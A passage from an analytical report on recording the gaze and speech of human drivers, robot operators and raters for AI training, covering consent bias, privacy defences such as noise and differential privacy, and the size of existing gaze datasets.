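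Some anecdotal evidence from actual overseers suggests the same. The Tesla owners who label their takeovers at random are one example. Another is Chris, who switched off Mercor's tracking software while he read instructions. His record would therefore have understated how much he read, which is the kind of thing a gaze study of raters would be designed to measure.

### Who would agree to be recorded?

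In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) analysed survey answers from 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany about eye tracking in augmented reality, which overlays images on a person's view of the world. In each question, people rated how comfortable they would feel with an app that could work out one of 11 things about them, such as alertness, stress, a heart condition or sexual preference. The question also specified who would receive the data and how long they would keep it.

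| What varied | Effect on comfort |
|---|---|
| Device | No detectable difference between glasses and a smartphone |
| Purpose | Higher for all 11 traits when the use seemed more beneficial to the user |
| Recipient | Lower for all 11 traits when work contacts could see the data than when it stayed on the device |
| Storage | No difference between a day and a month, but lower for five traits when storage was indefinite |
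| Country | Lower in Germany for eight traits |
| Gender | Lower among women for all 11 traits |

People were generally more comfortable with software receiving their data than with other people seeing it. For ten of the traits, there was no detectable difference in comfort between sending the data to the app's cloud and leaving it on the device. The comparison between countries is less certain because the American sample was representative in age, sex and ethnicity, with an average age of 44, while the German sample had an average age of 30.

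Recording by an employer combines several features that made people less comfortable: colleagues and managers may see the data, the company wants to keep it long enough to train models, and the main benefit goes to someone else. But alertness, the trait that matters most for safety drivers, was among those that people minded less.

Surveys that don't explain what gaze can reveal may overstate how comfortable people are with eye tracking. Earlier studies often found people fairly relaxed about it, but Bozkir and colleagues suspected that the participants hadn't understood what others could infer from their gaze. In their own survey, which named the inference each time, comfort rarely reached neutral. A company that told its drivers about health inferences would probably get fewer signed consent forms than one that mentioned only "gaze data".

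People who feel uncomfortable about being recorded may still allow it, however. Bozkir and colleagues describe a survey by Steil and colleagues in which people would share eye-tracking data only for research or if a government health agency co-owned it. In the Malaysian experiment, the students learned afterwards that a hidden tracker had recorded them. None of them asked for their data to be deleted, although they could have. They had little to lose, since the researchers had no power over their jobs.

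People can also avoid monitoring by turning down the job. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* reports research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017) suggesting that job candidates may be less likely to accept an offer from an employer that monitors heavily. Even if a company makes recording compulsory and nobody on its staff refuses, its recordings may still leave out the kind of driver who objects to being recorded.

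### When the refusers are different

Losing some drivers does little harm unless those who refuse differ from those who agree. Suppose that 60 of 100 drivers consent, and that hidden cues prompt 10% of their interventions but 25% of the refusers'. If every driver intervenes 100 times, hidden cues prompt 600 of the consenting drivers' 6,000 interventions and 1,000 of the refusers' 4,000. The true share is 1,600 out of 10,000, or 16%, but the share in the recordings is 10%.

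The size of the error is

(1 − c) × (a − b)

where c is the share of drivers who consent, a is the share of hidden cues among their interventions, and b is the share among the refusers'. Here it is 0.4 × (10 − 25), or −6 percentage points. Engineers deciding whether a sharper camera is worth its price would underestimate the problem by more than a third.

Recording the same 60 drivers for longer would not help. In the illustrative fleet, they would produce 90,000 interventions a year, enough to reduce the random error to about 0.2 percentage points, but the company's figure would still describe the wrong group.

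It also can't tell from the recordings whether they understate or overstate the problem. The drivers who refused might be experienced ones who notice subtle cues and don't want to give their skill away, in which case the recordings would understate it. Or they might be drivers who often take over late because they weren't watching, and hidden cues might prompt only 5% of their interventions. The true share would then be 8%, and the recordings would overstate the problem.

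Ordinary takeover logs can sometimes correct the error because they cover all 100 drivers. They could do so if, for example, hidden cues prompted 5% of every driver's daytime interventions and 30% of those at night, and the drivers who refused mostly worked nights.

| | 60 who consent | 40 who refuse | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions by day | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Interventions at night | 20% | 80% | 44% |
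| Share with a hidden cue | 10% | 25% | 16% |

The logs would show that 44% of all interventions happen at night, compared with 20% of the recorded ones. By giving the recorded night-time interventions more weight, the company could recover the correct figure: 0.56 × 5% + 0.44 × 30% = 16%. This works only if the two groups differ in something the logs contain. If the refusers are better at reading pedestrians, weighting by time of day will not correct for that.

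### What could reduce these problems?

Banning the use of recordings for discipline should in principle help with both problems, because drivers would have less reason to perform for the camera or to refuse. None of the studies described here tested such a ban on people whose gaze was recorded. The closest support comes from Risko and Kingstone's second experiment, in which people who believed the tracker was off looked around naturally. This suggests that promising not to use recordings for discipline could change drivers' behaviour, if they believe the promise.

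The purpose of monitoring seems to make little difference to workers' stress. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 when the purpose was safety or administration, 0.15 when it was performance, and 0.19 when the employer gave no reason. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) surveyed 391 workers at 29 German companies. Workers at companies with more kinds of monitoring reported more stress, and this link was no weaker where workers thought the monitoring supported their development, where managers involved them in decisions, or where the works council was influential. But the survey measured what workers thought the monitoring was for, so a written ban that a union can enforce might still do more than a friendly explanation.

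A company could measure part of the effect of being watched by randomly assigning its drivers each day to cars with or without an eye tracker. Ordinary logs would record the interventions in both. In a month, 100 drivers who each intervene once an hour would produce about 6,000 interventions in each kind of car. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 110, or 2%, so a 5% change in the intervention rate would probably show up. Interventions tend to cluster, for instance after a bad software update, so a real trial might need longer. The trial would also miss changes in gaze, because the company would have no gaze data from the cars without a tracker.

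The survey by Bozkir and colleagues suggests that fewer drivers would refuse if employers kept the recordings from coworkers, deleted them within about a month and gave drivers some benefit from them. It measured comfort with imaginary apps, so it doesn't show how many drivers these changes would persuade. Extra pay might persuade more drivers, but mainly those who need the money, and they may drive differently from those who still refuse. Where the law allows it, compulsory recording would include everyone who stayed in the job, but the least willing drivers would have the most reason to be careful about where they look and what they say.

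## Can the recordings be protected without losing what they are for?

Engineers studying the braking example need to know that the driver was looking at the pedestrian and not the van, but not who the driver was or how fast their eyes moved. A good defence would keep the gaze location and remove whatever identifies the person, but many of the usual defences work by blurring the location.

### At the sensor

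The simplest protection is to compute the gaze inside the glasses and delete the eye images immediately. This removes the iris pattern and many signs of sleepiness, and in the illustrative budget it saves €1.9 million a year in storage. But the company can then no longer recompute the gaze with better software, and the gaze points still contain the eye movements that identify people.

Other designs limit what the cameras capture. Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020), in *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, describe one that puts the eye camera slightly out of focus to make the iris harder to recognise, and another that closes a shutter over the scene camera when software detects a private scene. The software would need images of the scene to do this well, because programs using eye movements alone could tell private scenes from others only slightly more than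 60% of the time.

The scene camera also films pedestrians, who haven't agreed to be filmed. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes smart glasses that mask every person they detect before storing the video, and encrypt the original images so they can be restored with consent. If a pedestrian's look made the driver of a test car brake, the mask would hide it, and the pedestrian would be gone before anyone could ask for consent to restore the image.

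A more unusual idea is to use a lensless camera, in which a thin patterned mask replaces the lens and spreads the light from each point across the sensor, so the picture looks like a smear. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested whether this hides a person's identity. They simulated the mask's effect on existing eye images of 36 people, trained a program on 75 images of each person and tested it on another 25. It identified the right person 97.7% of the time from the ordinary images and 96.7% from the smeared ones. Guessing would have been right 2.8% of the time.

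The program seems to have relied on more than the eye's position in the frame and the brightness of the image. Six numbers describing these were enough to identify people 95.5% of the time. All the images of a person probably came from a single session, so the position of a slightly crooked headset could have identified its wearer. A program that relied on this might do worse on another day, when the headset would sit differently. But when Vimalkanth and Mitra statistically removed the influence of the six numbers, the program still identified 95.1% from the smeared images.

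They also assumed that every camera used the same mask and that its pattern was known. Giving each camera its own secret mask might protect people better. For now, a company has no good reason to treat a lensless camera as a privacy measure. The simulated camera also estimated gaze with an error of about 7°, which is far too large for finding a pedestrian.

### Altering the gaze data

A company can alter gaze recordings before sending them to a supplier or a university. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021) tested three simple ways of doing this. In one of its examples, a worker attends a union meeting in virtual reality under a false name, and the employer recognises the worker by their eye movements.

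The highest identification rate was 85%, for 18 people looking at panoramic images in a headset. Keeping only every third gaze point reduced it to 79%, rounding each point to a grid with cells about 6° wide reduced it to 48%, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10° reduced it to 30%, still well above the 6% expected from guessing.

David-John and colleagues tested how useful the altered data was by calculating how long each person had looked at marked objects, such as people or landmarks. The typical error was 6 milliseconds with fewer samples, 36 with noise and 247 with the grid. A fixation usually lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the grid could add or remove the equivalent of a whole fixation. A total can be accurate even if many individual points land on the wrong object, so noise may distort the data more than this measure shows.

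Smoothing replaces each gaze point with an average of its neighbours, which dulls the sharp eye movements that help to identify people. A neural network can learn a more selective filter. Aziz and Komogortsev (2025), in *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, trained a network to compress short pieces of a gaze recording into 32 numbers and rebuild them. Details that don't fit into the 32 numbers are lost, including many that differ from person to person. Adding noise to the numbers before rebuilding removes more detail.

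Aziz and Komogortsev tested the filter on recordings of 105 people following a jumping dot. The matcher developed by Lohr and Komogortsev identified 81.9% of them from the original recordings, 34.3% after compression alone and 10.5% with the most noise. Its equal error rate rose from 9.4% to 38.9%, where 50% would mean guessing. They retrained the matcher on the filtered data each time, which makes the result more convincing. *MIRAGE* warns that testing a defence only against a fixed recogniser can badly underestimate how much identifying information is left.

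At the strongest setting, the filter shifts the recorded gaze by about 1° and makes brief looks harder to pick out. One degree is within the normal error of many eye trackers, but it adds to the error the glasses already have. The filter doesn't change the timing, so a driver's reaction time could still help to identify them.

| Defence | Identified before | Identified after | Cost to usefulness |
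|---|---|---|---|
| Lensless camera (simulated) | 97.7% of 36 people | 96.7% | Gaze error of about 7° |
| Every third gaze point | 85% of 18 people | 79% | Small error in viewing time |
| Grid with 6° cells | 85% of 18 people | 48% | Can add or lose a whole look |
| Noise of 10° | 85% of 18 people | 30% | Most points miss a distant pedestrian |
| Learned filter with noise | 81.9% of 105 people | 10.5% | Gaze shifts by about 1° |

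The rows come from three studies with different people, tasks and matchers, so a lower figure alone does not show that one defence is better than another.

### Differential privacy

None of these methods guarantees anything about a better matcher that someone might build next year. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, by adding carefully measured random noise so that no single record can change the published result by much. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

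Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.48, including a driver's record can make any result at most 1.6 times as likely. With ε = 48, that limit rises to about 7 × 10²⁰, so the guarantee is practically useless.

A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution. The scale of the distribution is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. Suppose a company publishes how many of its 100 drivers looked at a new road sign. One driver can change the count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The published count would be off by about two on average, which is accurate enough to be useful.

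The same method makes an individual gaze point useless. If a driver's eyes could be pointing anywhere within 100°, the scale of the noise is 100 / 0.5 = 200°. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to totals over many people. *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) applied it to heatmaps, which show where people looked overall but leave out the order and speed of their eye movements. According to the paper, the privacy loss would be much greater if an attacker also had the speeds.

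Simple versions also have a weakness because they treat each gaze point as a separate record. Glasses that take 200 samples a second record 60 nearly identical points during a 0.3-second fixation. Each point gets its own random noise, so anyone can cancel most of the noise by averaging the 60 points. The values of ε add up, so protecting each point with ε = 0.5 gives the whole fixation a much weaker guarantee of ε = 30.

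Bozkir and colleagues studied this problem in a 2020 paper using recordings of 20 people reading comics, newspapers and textbooks. The data consisted of 52 measures, such as blink rate, each calculated over 30 seconds and updated every half second, so neighbouring values shared almost all their data. One existing method breaks each measure into slow and fast waves and adds noise to the slow ones. Even with ε = 0.48, programs trained on the noisy data identified every reader.

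The test favoured the attacker, whose program learned from the first half of each protected recording and then had to identify the reader from the second half. The added noise ran through both halves, so the program may have recognised the noise instead of the reader. Recognising the noise would still matter if a company released one long recording in pieces.

Bozkir and colleagues did better by cutting the measures into blocks and adding noise to the change from one value to the next, because the changes are much less alike than the values. With the longest blocks, their programs identified at most 28% of the readers, compared with 5% for guessing. The data also became less useful, as the best program could tell which kind of text someone was reading 60% of the time, down from 87% with the earlier method.

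### How much noise hides a pedestrian?

A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 30 m away spans 2 × arctan(0.25 / 30), or about 0.95°. Suppose the driver looks at the pedestrian's centre, the eye tracker makes no error, and the company adds normally distributed horizontal noise with a standard deviation of σ degrees. The share of gaze points that still land on the pedestrian is

2Φ(0.477 / σ) − 1

where 0.477° is half the pedestrian's width and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ = 2°, the share is only about 19%. The rest land on the van, the road or whatever else is next to the pedestrian.

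Engineers can recover some of the loss by averaging, just as an attacker can. The last column shows how often the average of 60 points, each with its own noise, lands on the pedestrian.

| Noise (σ) | Single points that hit | Averages of 60 points that hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 2° | 19% | 94% |
| 5° | 8% | 54% |
| 10° | 4% | 29% |

With 2° of noise, engineers can still find the pedestrian by averaging the samples. Averaging is much worse at recovering the speed of the eye's jumps, because each jump lasts only a few samples. In principle, mild noise could therefore hide a driver's eye speeds and still show what they looked at. But the averages also show where the driver's eyes rest and for how long, which can help to identify the driver. Even with 10° of noise, which would make the engineers miss the pedestrian about seven times out of ten, David-John and colleagues'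 program still identified 30% of people.

A company could keep averaging from removing the noise by applying the same random shift to every gaze sample in a fixation. The middle column would then apply to the engineers too, and 2° of noise would hide the pedestrian in four cases out of five.

The problem is smaller at 10 m, where the pedestrian spans 2.9° and 53% of single gaze points would land on the pedestrian with 2° of noise. But the 30 m case matters more to a driver who has to decide early whether to brake.

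### Naming the object on the device

The car can avoid this problem if its software matches the exact gaze points to the scene video, writes "pedestrian, 0.4 seconds" in the log and only then deletes the coordinates. David-John and colleagues proposed a similar design, which they call a Gatekeeper. On request, it gives an application the length of time someone looked at a particular area, without passing on the gaze points. They did not measure how well this prevents identification.

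Object labels leave out the eye speeds that matching programs use to identify people, but they still reveal habits, such as how often a driver checks the left mirror. In the closest measurement, by Vimalkanth and Mitra, gaze directions estimated by a network identified people 72.6% of the time, and rounding each direction to one of 128 cells reduced this to 38.1%. Most people's gaze fell into only one or a few cells, so the program may have learned where each person looked in that particular recording. Drivers in traffic look at many more things, so their labels might be harder to match to them.

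A label naming the object distinguishes the pedestrian from the van, but rounding gaze positions to cells may not. The cells were about 5.6° wide, or 3 m at a distance of 30 m, so both could easily fall in the same one.

The discarded data can identify people, so it must not be kept. Vimalkanth and Mitra also tested the remainder, which is the difference between the exact direction and the centre of its cell, and identified people from it alone 62.1% of the time. An engineer who logged these remainders to look for bugs would undo much of the protection.

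The eye tracker's error can make a label wrong, and nobody can check a doubtful label once the video is gone. The log could show the uncertainty by listing both the van and the pedestrian, with a probability for each.

The software can also label only the things on its list. The list will include "pedestrian" but may not include "pedestrian looking at the car", even if that was the cue the driver responded to. Hidden cues are especially likely to be missing, since the developers did not think of them or could not detect them. If a driver brakes because exhaust is coming from a parked van that is about to pull out, the label will probably be "van", which makes the braking look needless.

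A spoken reason would fill some of these gaps. The car could also save a small picture of what the driver was looking at, but only when the software can't name it or the label doesn't fit the spoken reason. If this happened in 5% of the illustrative fleet's interventions, the company would store 7,500 pictures a year instead of 540 terabytes of video.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Normally someone has to decrypt a file before they can analyse it. Ozdel, Nader and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking*, let two organisations compare gaze recordings without showing them to each other. It works roughly like this:

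1. Each organisation turns its recording into a scanpath, which is the sequence of places where the person looked.
2. One organisation breaks the comparison down into simple logical steps and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random code.
3. The other organisation works through the steps. At each one it can unlock a single result, but it can't tell whether that result stands for 0 or 1.
4. The last step reveals how similar the two scanpaths are, and nothing else about where either person looked.

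One widely used comparison method took 16 milliseconds and 13.6 MB of data traffic for scanpaths of about 59 fixations, taken from 25 seconds of viewing. It gave the same score as with unencrypted data. The encryption in *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) had needed about 2,270 seconds for a similar task. The new method took 1.9 seconds over a slow internet connection. A more detailed comparison of longer scanpaths was much less practical, taking 8.5 seconds on a single computer and 22 minutes over the slow connection.

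At the fastest speed, a company could compare the 30 seconds before one intervention with the 30 seconds before each of 150,000 others in about 40 minutes, using 2 terabytes of network traffic. It might learn that drivers at another company scan the road the same way before they brake. But an engineer couldn't tell from a similarity score that the driver was looking at a pedestrian's face.

Encryption also doesn't stop an authorised user from running a harmful comparison. Someone allowed to compare an unnamed recording with named ones could guess whose it is by picking the match with the highest score. Ozdel and colleagues did not test how often this guess would be right. Their method compares where people looked but not how fast their eyes moved, so it may identify people less well than a method designed to do so. A company would still need to restrict which comparisons it allows.

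Federated training suits the engineers better if their aim is to train a model. Each car or depot trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model's internal settings. The gaze points stay exact, so a method such as Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze mask could work as before. Ozdel and colleagues mention systems that train gaze estimators this way, but give no figures for how well those systems prevent identification. The engineers could not watch the clips either, so the model might get better at predicting when people brake without anyone finding out that the car needs a sharper camera.

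### Protecting speech

For speech, a company can transcribe the driver's explanation in the car and delete the audio. This removes background sounds and the driver's voice, including any hoarseness, but a remark about new tablets would remain in the text.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 contest to disguise voices while keeping the words and the emotion. The entry with the strongest protection transcribed each recording and had a synthetic voice read out the text. This raised the equal error rate for recognising the speaker from 4.6% to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, even though the attacker had the same disguising software and had retrained the recogniser on its output.

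The speakers were reading audiobooks aloud, however, so the words were not their own. A driver's favourite phrases could still give them away.

Disguising the voice raised the share of wrong words in the transcript from 1.85% to 3.75%. If errors were spread evenly, the chance of at least one wrong word in a 19-word explanation would rise from about 30% to about 50%. A company that needs only text can avoid the extra errors by keeping the original transcript and not creating a synthetic voice. A transcript of speech in a noisy car would probably still contain more mistakes than one made from an audiobook.

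Replacing the original voices with a synthetic one removes most of the emotion. A program that had to choose between four emotions was right 71% of the time with the original voices and 30.6% with the synthetic one. This could be an advantage for an employer in the EU, where the law forbids most emotion recognition at work.

Engineers who want to hear how alarmed a driver was would need a method that changes the voice but keeps its tone. With one such entry, 61% of emotions could still be recognised and only 2.4% of words were wrong, but the equal error rate was only 34.5%. Attacks have since improved. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the best attackers reduced the error rates of several such systems by 25% to 44% compared with the standard attacker. A similar reduction would lower 34.5% to between 19% and 26%. The 2026 contest again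 gives the attacker the disguising software, according to *Listen to the Features* (2026), so a company should not count on keeping its method secret.

### Who holds the files, and for how long

If the engineers need exact gaze points and real video, the remaining option is to restrict who can open the recordings. Anyone with access can still use them as fully as before, and can identify the people recorded just as easily.

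Separate custody means no single party can open a recording. In one version of their system, Ozdel and colleagues split the key to each encrypted file between a storage server and an authorised user. The two could still open the file by working together, and the researchers suggest dividing the server's part between two servers or giving it to a trusted key manager. An employer could give one part to the works council or the union. A manager who wanted to see a driver's recording would then have to ask the drivers' representatives.

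A deletion date limits the damage if custody fails. If the illustrative fleet deleted each recording after a month, a thief could take recordings of only about 12,500 interventions at any one time, instead of a full year's 150,000. The engineers would have to finish with each recording within the month and could not return to it later with new questions. Keeping the object labels and transcripts for longer would reduce this loss.

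A ban on using recordings for discipline leaves them just as useful to engineers and directly addresses what many drivers fear. Unlike noise or encryption, it depends on the employer keeping its word, which is the issue in the dispute over UPS's sensors. It also doesn't bind prosecutors or courts.

Deleting a recording early also keeps it from prosecutors, unless the company has to preserve it after a crash. But deletion can hurt the driver, as in VTTI's port drive, where nobody could check the alerts because there was no video. The company could let drivers release their own recordings before the deletion date to challenge a false alert.

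## How far do these burdens limit collection at scale, and what can replace it?

The illustrative fleet of 100 safety drivers would record 150,000 hours in a year. Published datasets that pair people's gaze with their actions are far smaller. Most contain between a few hours and about a hundred hours of recordings, often from fewer than 50 people.

### The size of the gap

DR(eye)VE, an early driving dataset, contains six hours of recordings from eight drivers who wore eye-tracking glasses on real roads, according to *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023). In *TransGaze-Object*, Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) similarly recorded professional drivers in Kanpur, India, and compared their data with Look Both Ways, a 2022 dataset of 28 drivers. Other researchers tracked the eyes of people watching driving videos in a laboratory. *Predicting Driver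 Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) used this method for the BDD-A dataset, and *DADA-2000* (2019) used it with videos of accidents.

The robot datasets come from people who steer a robot remotely while watching its camera feed. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker attached to a screen. An earlier dataset, DAA, used a headset, as did GAZEMANI, the dataset from *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026). For chatbots, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they rated pairs of answers written by language models.

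| Dataset | Year | People | Amount | Eye tracker | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE | 2016 | 8 | 6 hours | Glasses | Driving |
| BDD-A | 2017 | 45 | 1,232 videos | Laboratory tracker | Watching driving |
| Atari-HEAD | 2019 | 4 | 117 hours | Desktop tracker | Playing games |
| DADA-2000 | 2019 | 5 per frame | 2,000 videos | Laboratory tracker | Watching accidents |
| Look Both Ways | 2022 | 28 | 123,000 image pairs | – | Driving |
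| DAA | 2024 | – | 150 hours | Headset | Controlling a robot |
| OASST-ETC | 2025 | 24 | 1,440 ratings | Consumer screen tracker | Rating answers |
| Kanpur drivers | 2026 | 35 | 21 hours | Glasses | Driving |
| GAZEMANI | 2026 | – | 6.4 hours | Headset | Controlling a robot |
| GazeAct | 2026 | 20 | 100 hours | Desktop tracker | Controlling a robot |

The hours for DAA, GazeAct and the Kanpur drivers follow from the number of recordings or images and their spacing or average length.

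How much less gaze data there is than other data depends on the activity. DROID, a large robot dataset without gaze, contains 76,000 demonstrations averaging 16.6 seconds, or about 350 hours in total. The takeovers that Ren and colleagues used total 186 hours, at a minute each, and the cars saved only this part of the driving. OASST1, from which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took their answers, has 461,292 ratings.

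| Activity | Most data with gaze in the table above | Data without gaze | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a robot | 150 hours | 350 hours | 2 |
| Driving | 21 hours | 186 hours | 9 |
| Rating answers | 1,440 ratings | 461,292 ratings | 320 |

The gap is smallest for robots, probably because the operator already sits at a screen or wears a headset, and an eye tracker fits into either. But academic robot datasets are small by commercial standards. The startup Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours of ordinary first-person video in a month, nearly 7,000 times as much as DAA.

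### Why the samples are small

Several researchers say cost limits the collection of gaze data at scale. Krafka, Khosla and colleagues (2016) write in *Eye Tracking for Everyone* that inviting people to a laboratory is costly and inefficient, and that the resulting data has too little variety. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues name expensive equipment and privacy concerns as obstacles to collecting gaze data from readers.

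Part of the burden is labour that a bigger equipment budget would not remove. Ishida and colleagues needed about six hours per participant to mark the positions of the cutlery, its destination and the hand or gripper in the video. That comes to roughly 96 hours for 16 people, even though the task was only to pick up a fork or spoon and put it down.

In driving, the moments worth studying are also rare. *MEDIRL* (2019), a study of drivers' attention before rear-end collisions, describes collecting enough eye movements in accident-prone situations as "nearly impossible". The BDD-A researchers used a laboratory for the same reason. This problem would remain even if eye trackers were free and every driver agreed to wear one.

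Refusal is harder to measure. Papers normally describe the people who took part, so someone who ignores a recruitment poster does not appear in the data. Sharma and colleagues recruited 41 professional drivers and lost the data from six of them because a storage device broke. The drivers had agreed to be recorded, but by a university that had an ethics committee and no power over their jobs.

All 41 drivers were men, because very few women drive professionally in the area. Everyone in the chatbot study had at least a master's degree. Recording more hours from the same kinds of people would not make these samples more diverse.

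DROID and similar robot datasets record what the operator did but not where they looked. Their makers may never have wanted gaze data, so its absence is not evidence that privacy rules or expensive hardware prevented its collection.

Gaze may also be the wrong thing to record. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, notes that a recording shows where drivers looked, not where they should have looked for safety. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *FocusDrive*, wanted to teach a driving model which object mattered to each decision. They judged that gaze alone would not show this, so they had an annotator click on the important object in 13.1% of the training scenes. The clicks, combined with a new way of referring to parts of the image, raised the model's driving score from 90.2 to 91.1 out of 100. A click costs much less than a gaze recording and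 reveals nothing about a driver's health. But the annotator sees only what the camera recorded, so clicks cannot recover a cue that the camera missed.

### Training a predictor on a small sample

If a few people's gaze is enough to train a program that predicts where others would look, most overseers will never need to wear an eye tracker. The robot experiments give this idea some support.

Zhou and colleagues drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image wherever the operator had been looking, and trained the robot on the marked images. They also trained a separate small network to predict the crosshair's position from the images and the instruction. The robot then used these predictions, so it needed no eye tracker. Its average success rate over six tasks was 56.0%, compared with 26.3% for a robot trained without gaze.

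In a task where the robot had to catch a rolling ball, it succeeded 52% of the time with a crosshair at the predicted gaze point, 14% with no crosshair and 10% with a randomly placed one, so the improvement doesn't come from just having a mark on the picture. A crosshair on the ball's current position gave 12%, and one on its calculated future position 38%. Almost a second before they began to move, people had looked at the place where they would meet the ball, and the predictor had learned to do something similar.

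Some gaze methods worked with very little data. The robot learned to put a toilet roll on a spindle from 200 demonstrations lasting 25 minutes in total, and gaze raised its success rate from 18% to 72%. However, the gaze predictor learned from all six tasks, which took 6.4 hours. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze mask worked with 71 minutes of simulated driving.

Zhou and colleagues still recorded gaze in every demonstration. Their predictor replaced the eye tracker in the finished robot, but an employer would want to replace it during data collection. Pani and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained robots on six tasks with gaze recorded from the operators, with gaze estimated by an existing program, and with no gaze data.

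| Gaze used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Estimated by a program | 67.2% |
| Recorded from the operators | 73.5% |

The estimated gaze gave 55% of the improvement that real gaze gave, and nobody had to record the operators' eyes. A program trained on the gaze of a few of those operators might do better. Saran and colleagues also used predicted gaze, from a network trained on the gaze of real players, and improved the scores of a simple imitation method by an average of 95% over 20 Atari games.

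Gaze data can also make a robot perform worse. When Pani and colleagues gave the gaze data too much weight, average success fell to 38.0%. In Zhou and colleagues' towel-folding task, a method that used the recorded gaze only during training cut success from 42% to 20%, while the crosshair left it almost unchanged at 44%. A company would have to find out which method suits its task before it could say how much gaze data it needs.

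For drivers, a predictor can use a camera pointed at the face. Sharma and colleagues trained one on data from 26 of the Kanpur drivers, using the glasses to establish the right answers. It predicts which object the driver is looking at from a picture of the driver's face and the positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and signs. With three new drivers it was right 60% of the time, compared with 51% for a method that first estimated the gaze point and then chose the nearest object. A fleet could therefore put glasses on a few drivers and dashboard cameras in the other cars, but four labels in ten would be wrong, and the cameras would still film everyone's face.

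Programs can also predict how people read. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) added predicted reading times to a reward model, a program that scores chatbot answers during training. The predictions were based on public recordings of people reading, so no rater had to be recorded.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues compared predicted reading data with real recordings. Their participants spent slightly longer per word on answers that the original dataset marked as worse (d = 0.20). If the differences follow a bell curve, the worse answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In the predicted data, the effect was 0.12, or about 55% of pairs. For answers on which all participants agreed, only the real data showed a significant difference. The predictor had not been trained on recordings of people choosing between answers, and such training might help.

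### The cue that a predictor cannot see

Predicted gaze has a weakness that matters a good deal for hidden cues. Let X be everything the car's sensors recorded and C the hidden cue, such as a pedestrian's glance that the camera failed to capture. A predictor computes its gaze point from X alone, so

P(C | X, predicted gaze) = P(C | X)

Predicted gaze adds no information about the cue in that event for anyone who already has the sensor data, however accurate the predictor is on average. Recorded gaze can add information, because the driver's eyes were responding to the street itself, not to the video.

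Predicted gaze is still useful when the recording contains the cue but the model has missed it, as with the rolling ball, which was in plain view of the robot's camera. If a pedestrian's turned head is just visible, a predictor trained on many drivers might direct the model towards it. If the face is a six-pixel blur, the predictor may still point to the pedestrian, but only because drivers usually look at pedestrians.

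Even visible cues may be too rare or too personal for a predictor to learn. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and recorded maps of drivers' attention, where 1 is a perfect match. Their program scored 0.639 in normal driving, 0.670 in safety-critical scenes and 0.515 in accidents. All eight methods they compared did worst on accidents. According to *DiffAttn* (2026), five people viewed each accident frame and four viewed each BDD-A frame, so a shortage of viewers probably doesn't explain the lower accident scores.

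The recorded maps themselves hide unusual looks. Each DR(eye)VE map combines gaze points over a full second, partly to reduce the biases of individual drivers. A 0.3-second look at a pedestrian's face would make up less than a third of such a map. Combining several viewers' maps gives even less weight to a look that only one experienced driver would make. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) notes that most predictors learn from the images without being told what the driver is trying to do. They therefore have little basis for predicting that a driver about to turn left will look somewhere else.

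A predictor might work better as a filter. A car could compare the driver's real gaze with the predicted gaze and save a clip only when the two differ, which would discard ordinary looks at the car in front. But the saved clips would include every lapse of attention along with the useful, unexpected looks, and each driver would still need an eye tracker.

### Cheaper ways to record people

Phones already have a camera that faces the user. In 2016, Krafka and colleagues used these cameras to build GazeCapture, a set of recordings of 1,474 people. They recruited 1,103 of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $1 to $1.50 for about ten minutes. At the top rate, those payments total about $1,650, much less than the price of one pair of Neon glasses.

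With no technician in the room, the app had to check that people were paying attention. It showed a pulsating dot for about two seconds, then flashed a letter L or R for a twentieth of a second. People had to tap the matching side of the screen and repeat the dot if they got it wrong. About 61% of the 2.4 million images were usable, meaning software could find both a face and eyes in them.

A network trained on these images had an average error of 1.71 cm on phones and 2.53 cm on tablets without calibration, and 1.34 cm and 2.12 cm with it. Assuming people hold a phone 30 cm away, 1.71 cm is about 3.3°. Ten years later, the webcam systems described earlier have errors of 1.8° to 5.1°, so gaze tracking with ordinary cameras has improved only modestly, if at all. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) trained its gaze estimators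 on three public collections of faces, but people in its driving simulator still had to look at calibration dots.

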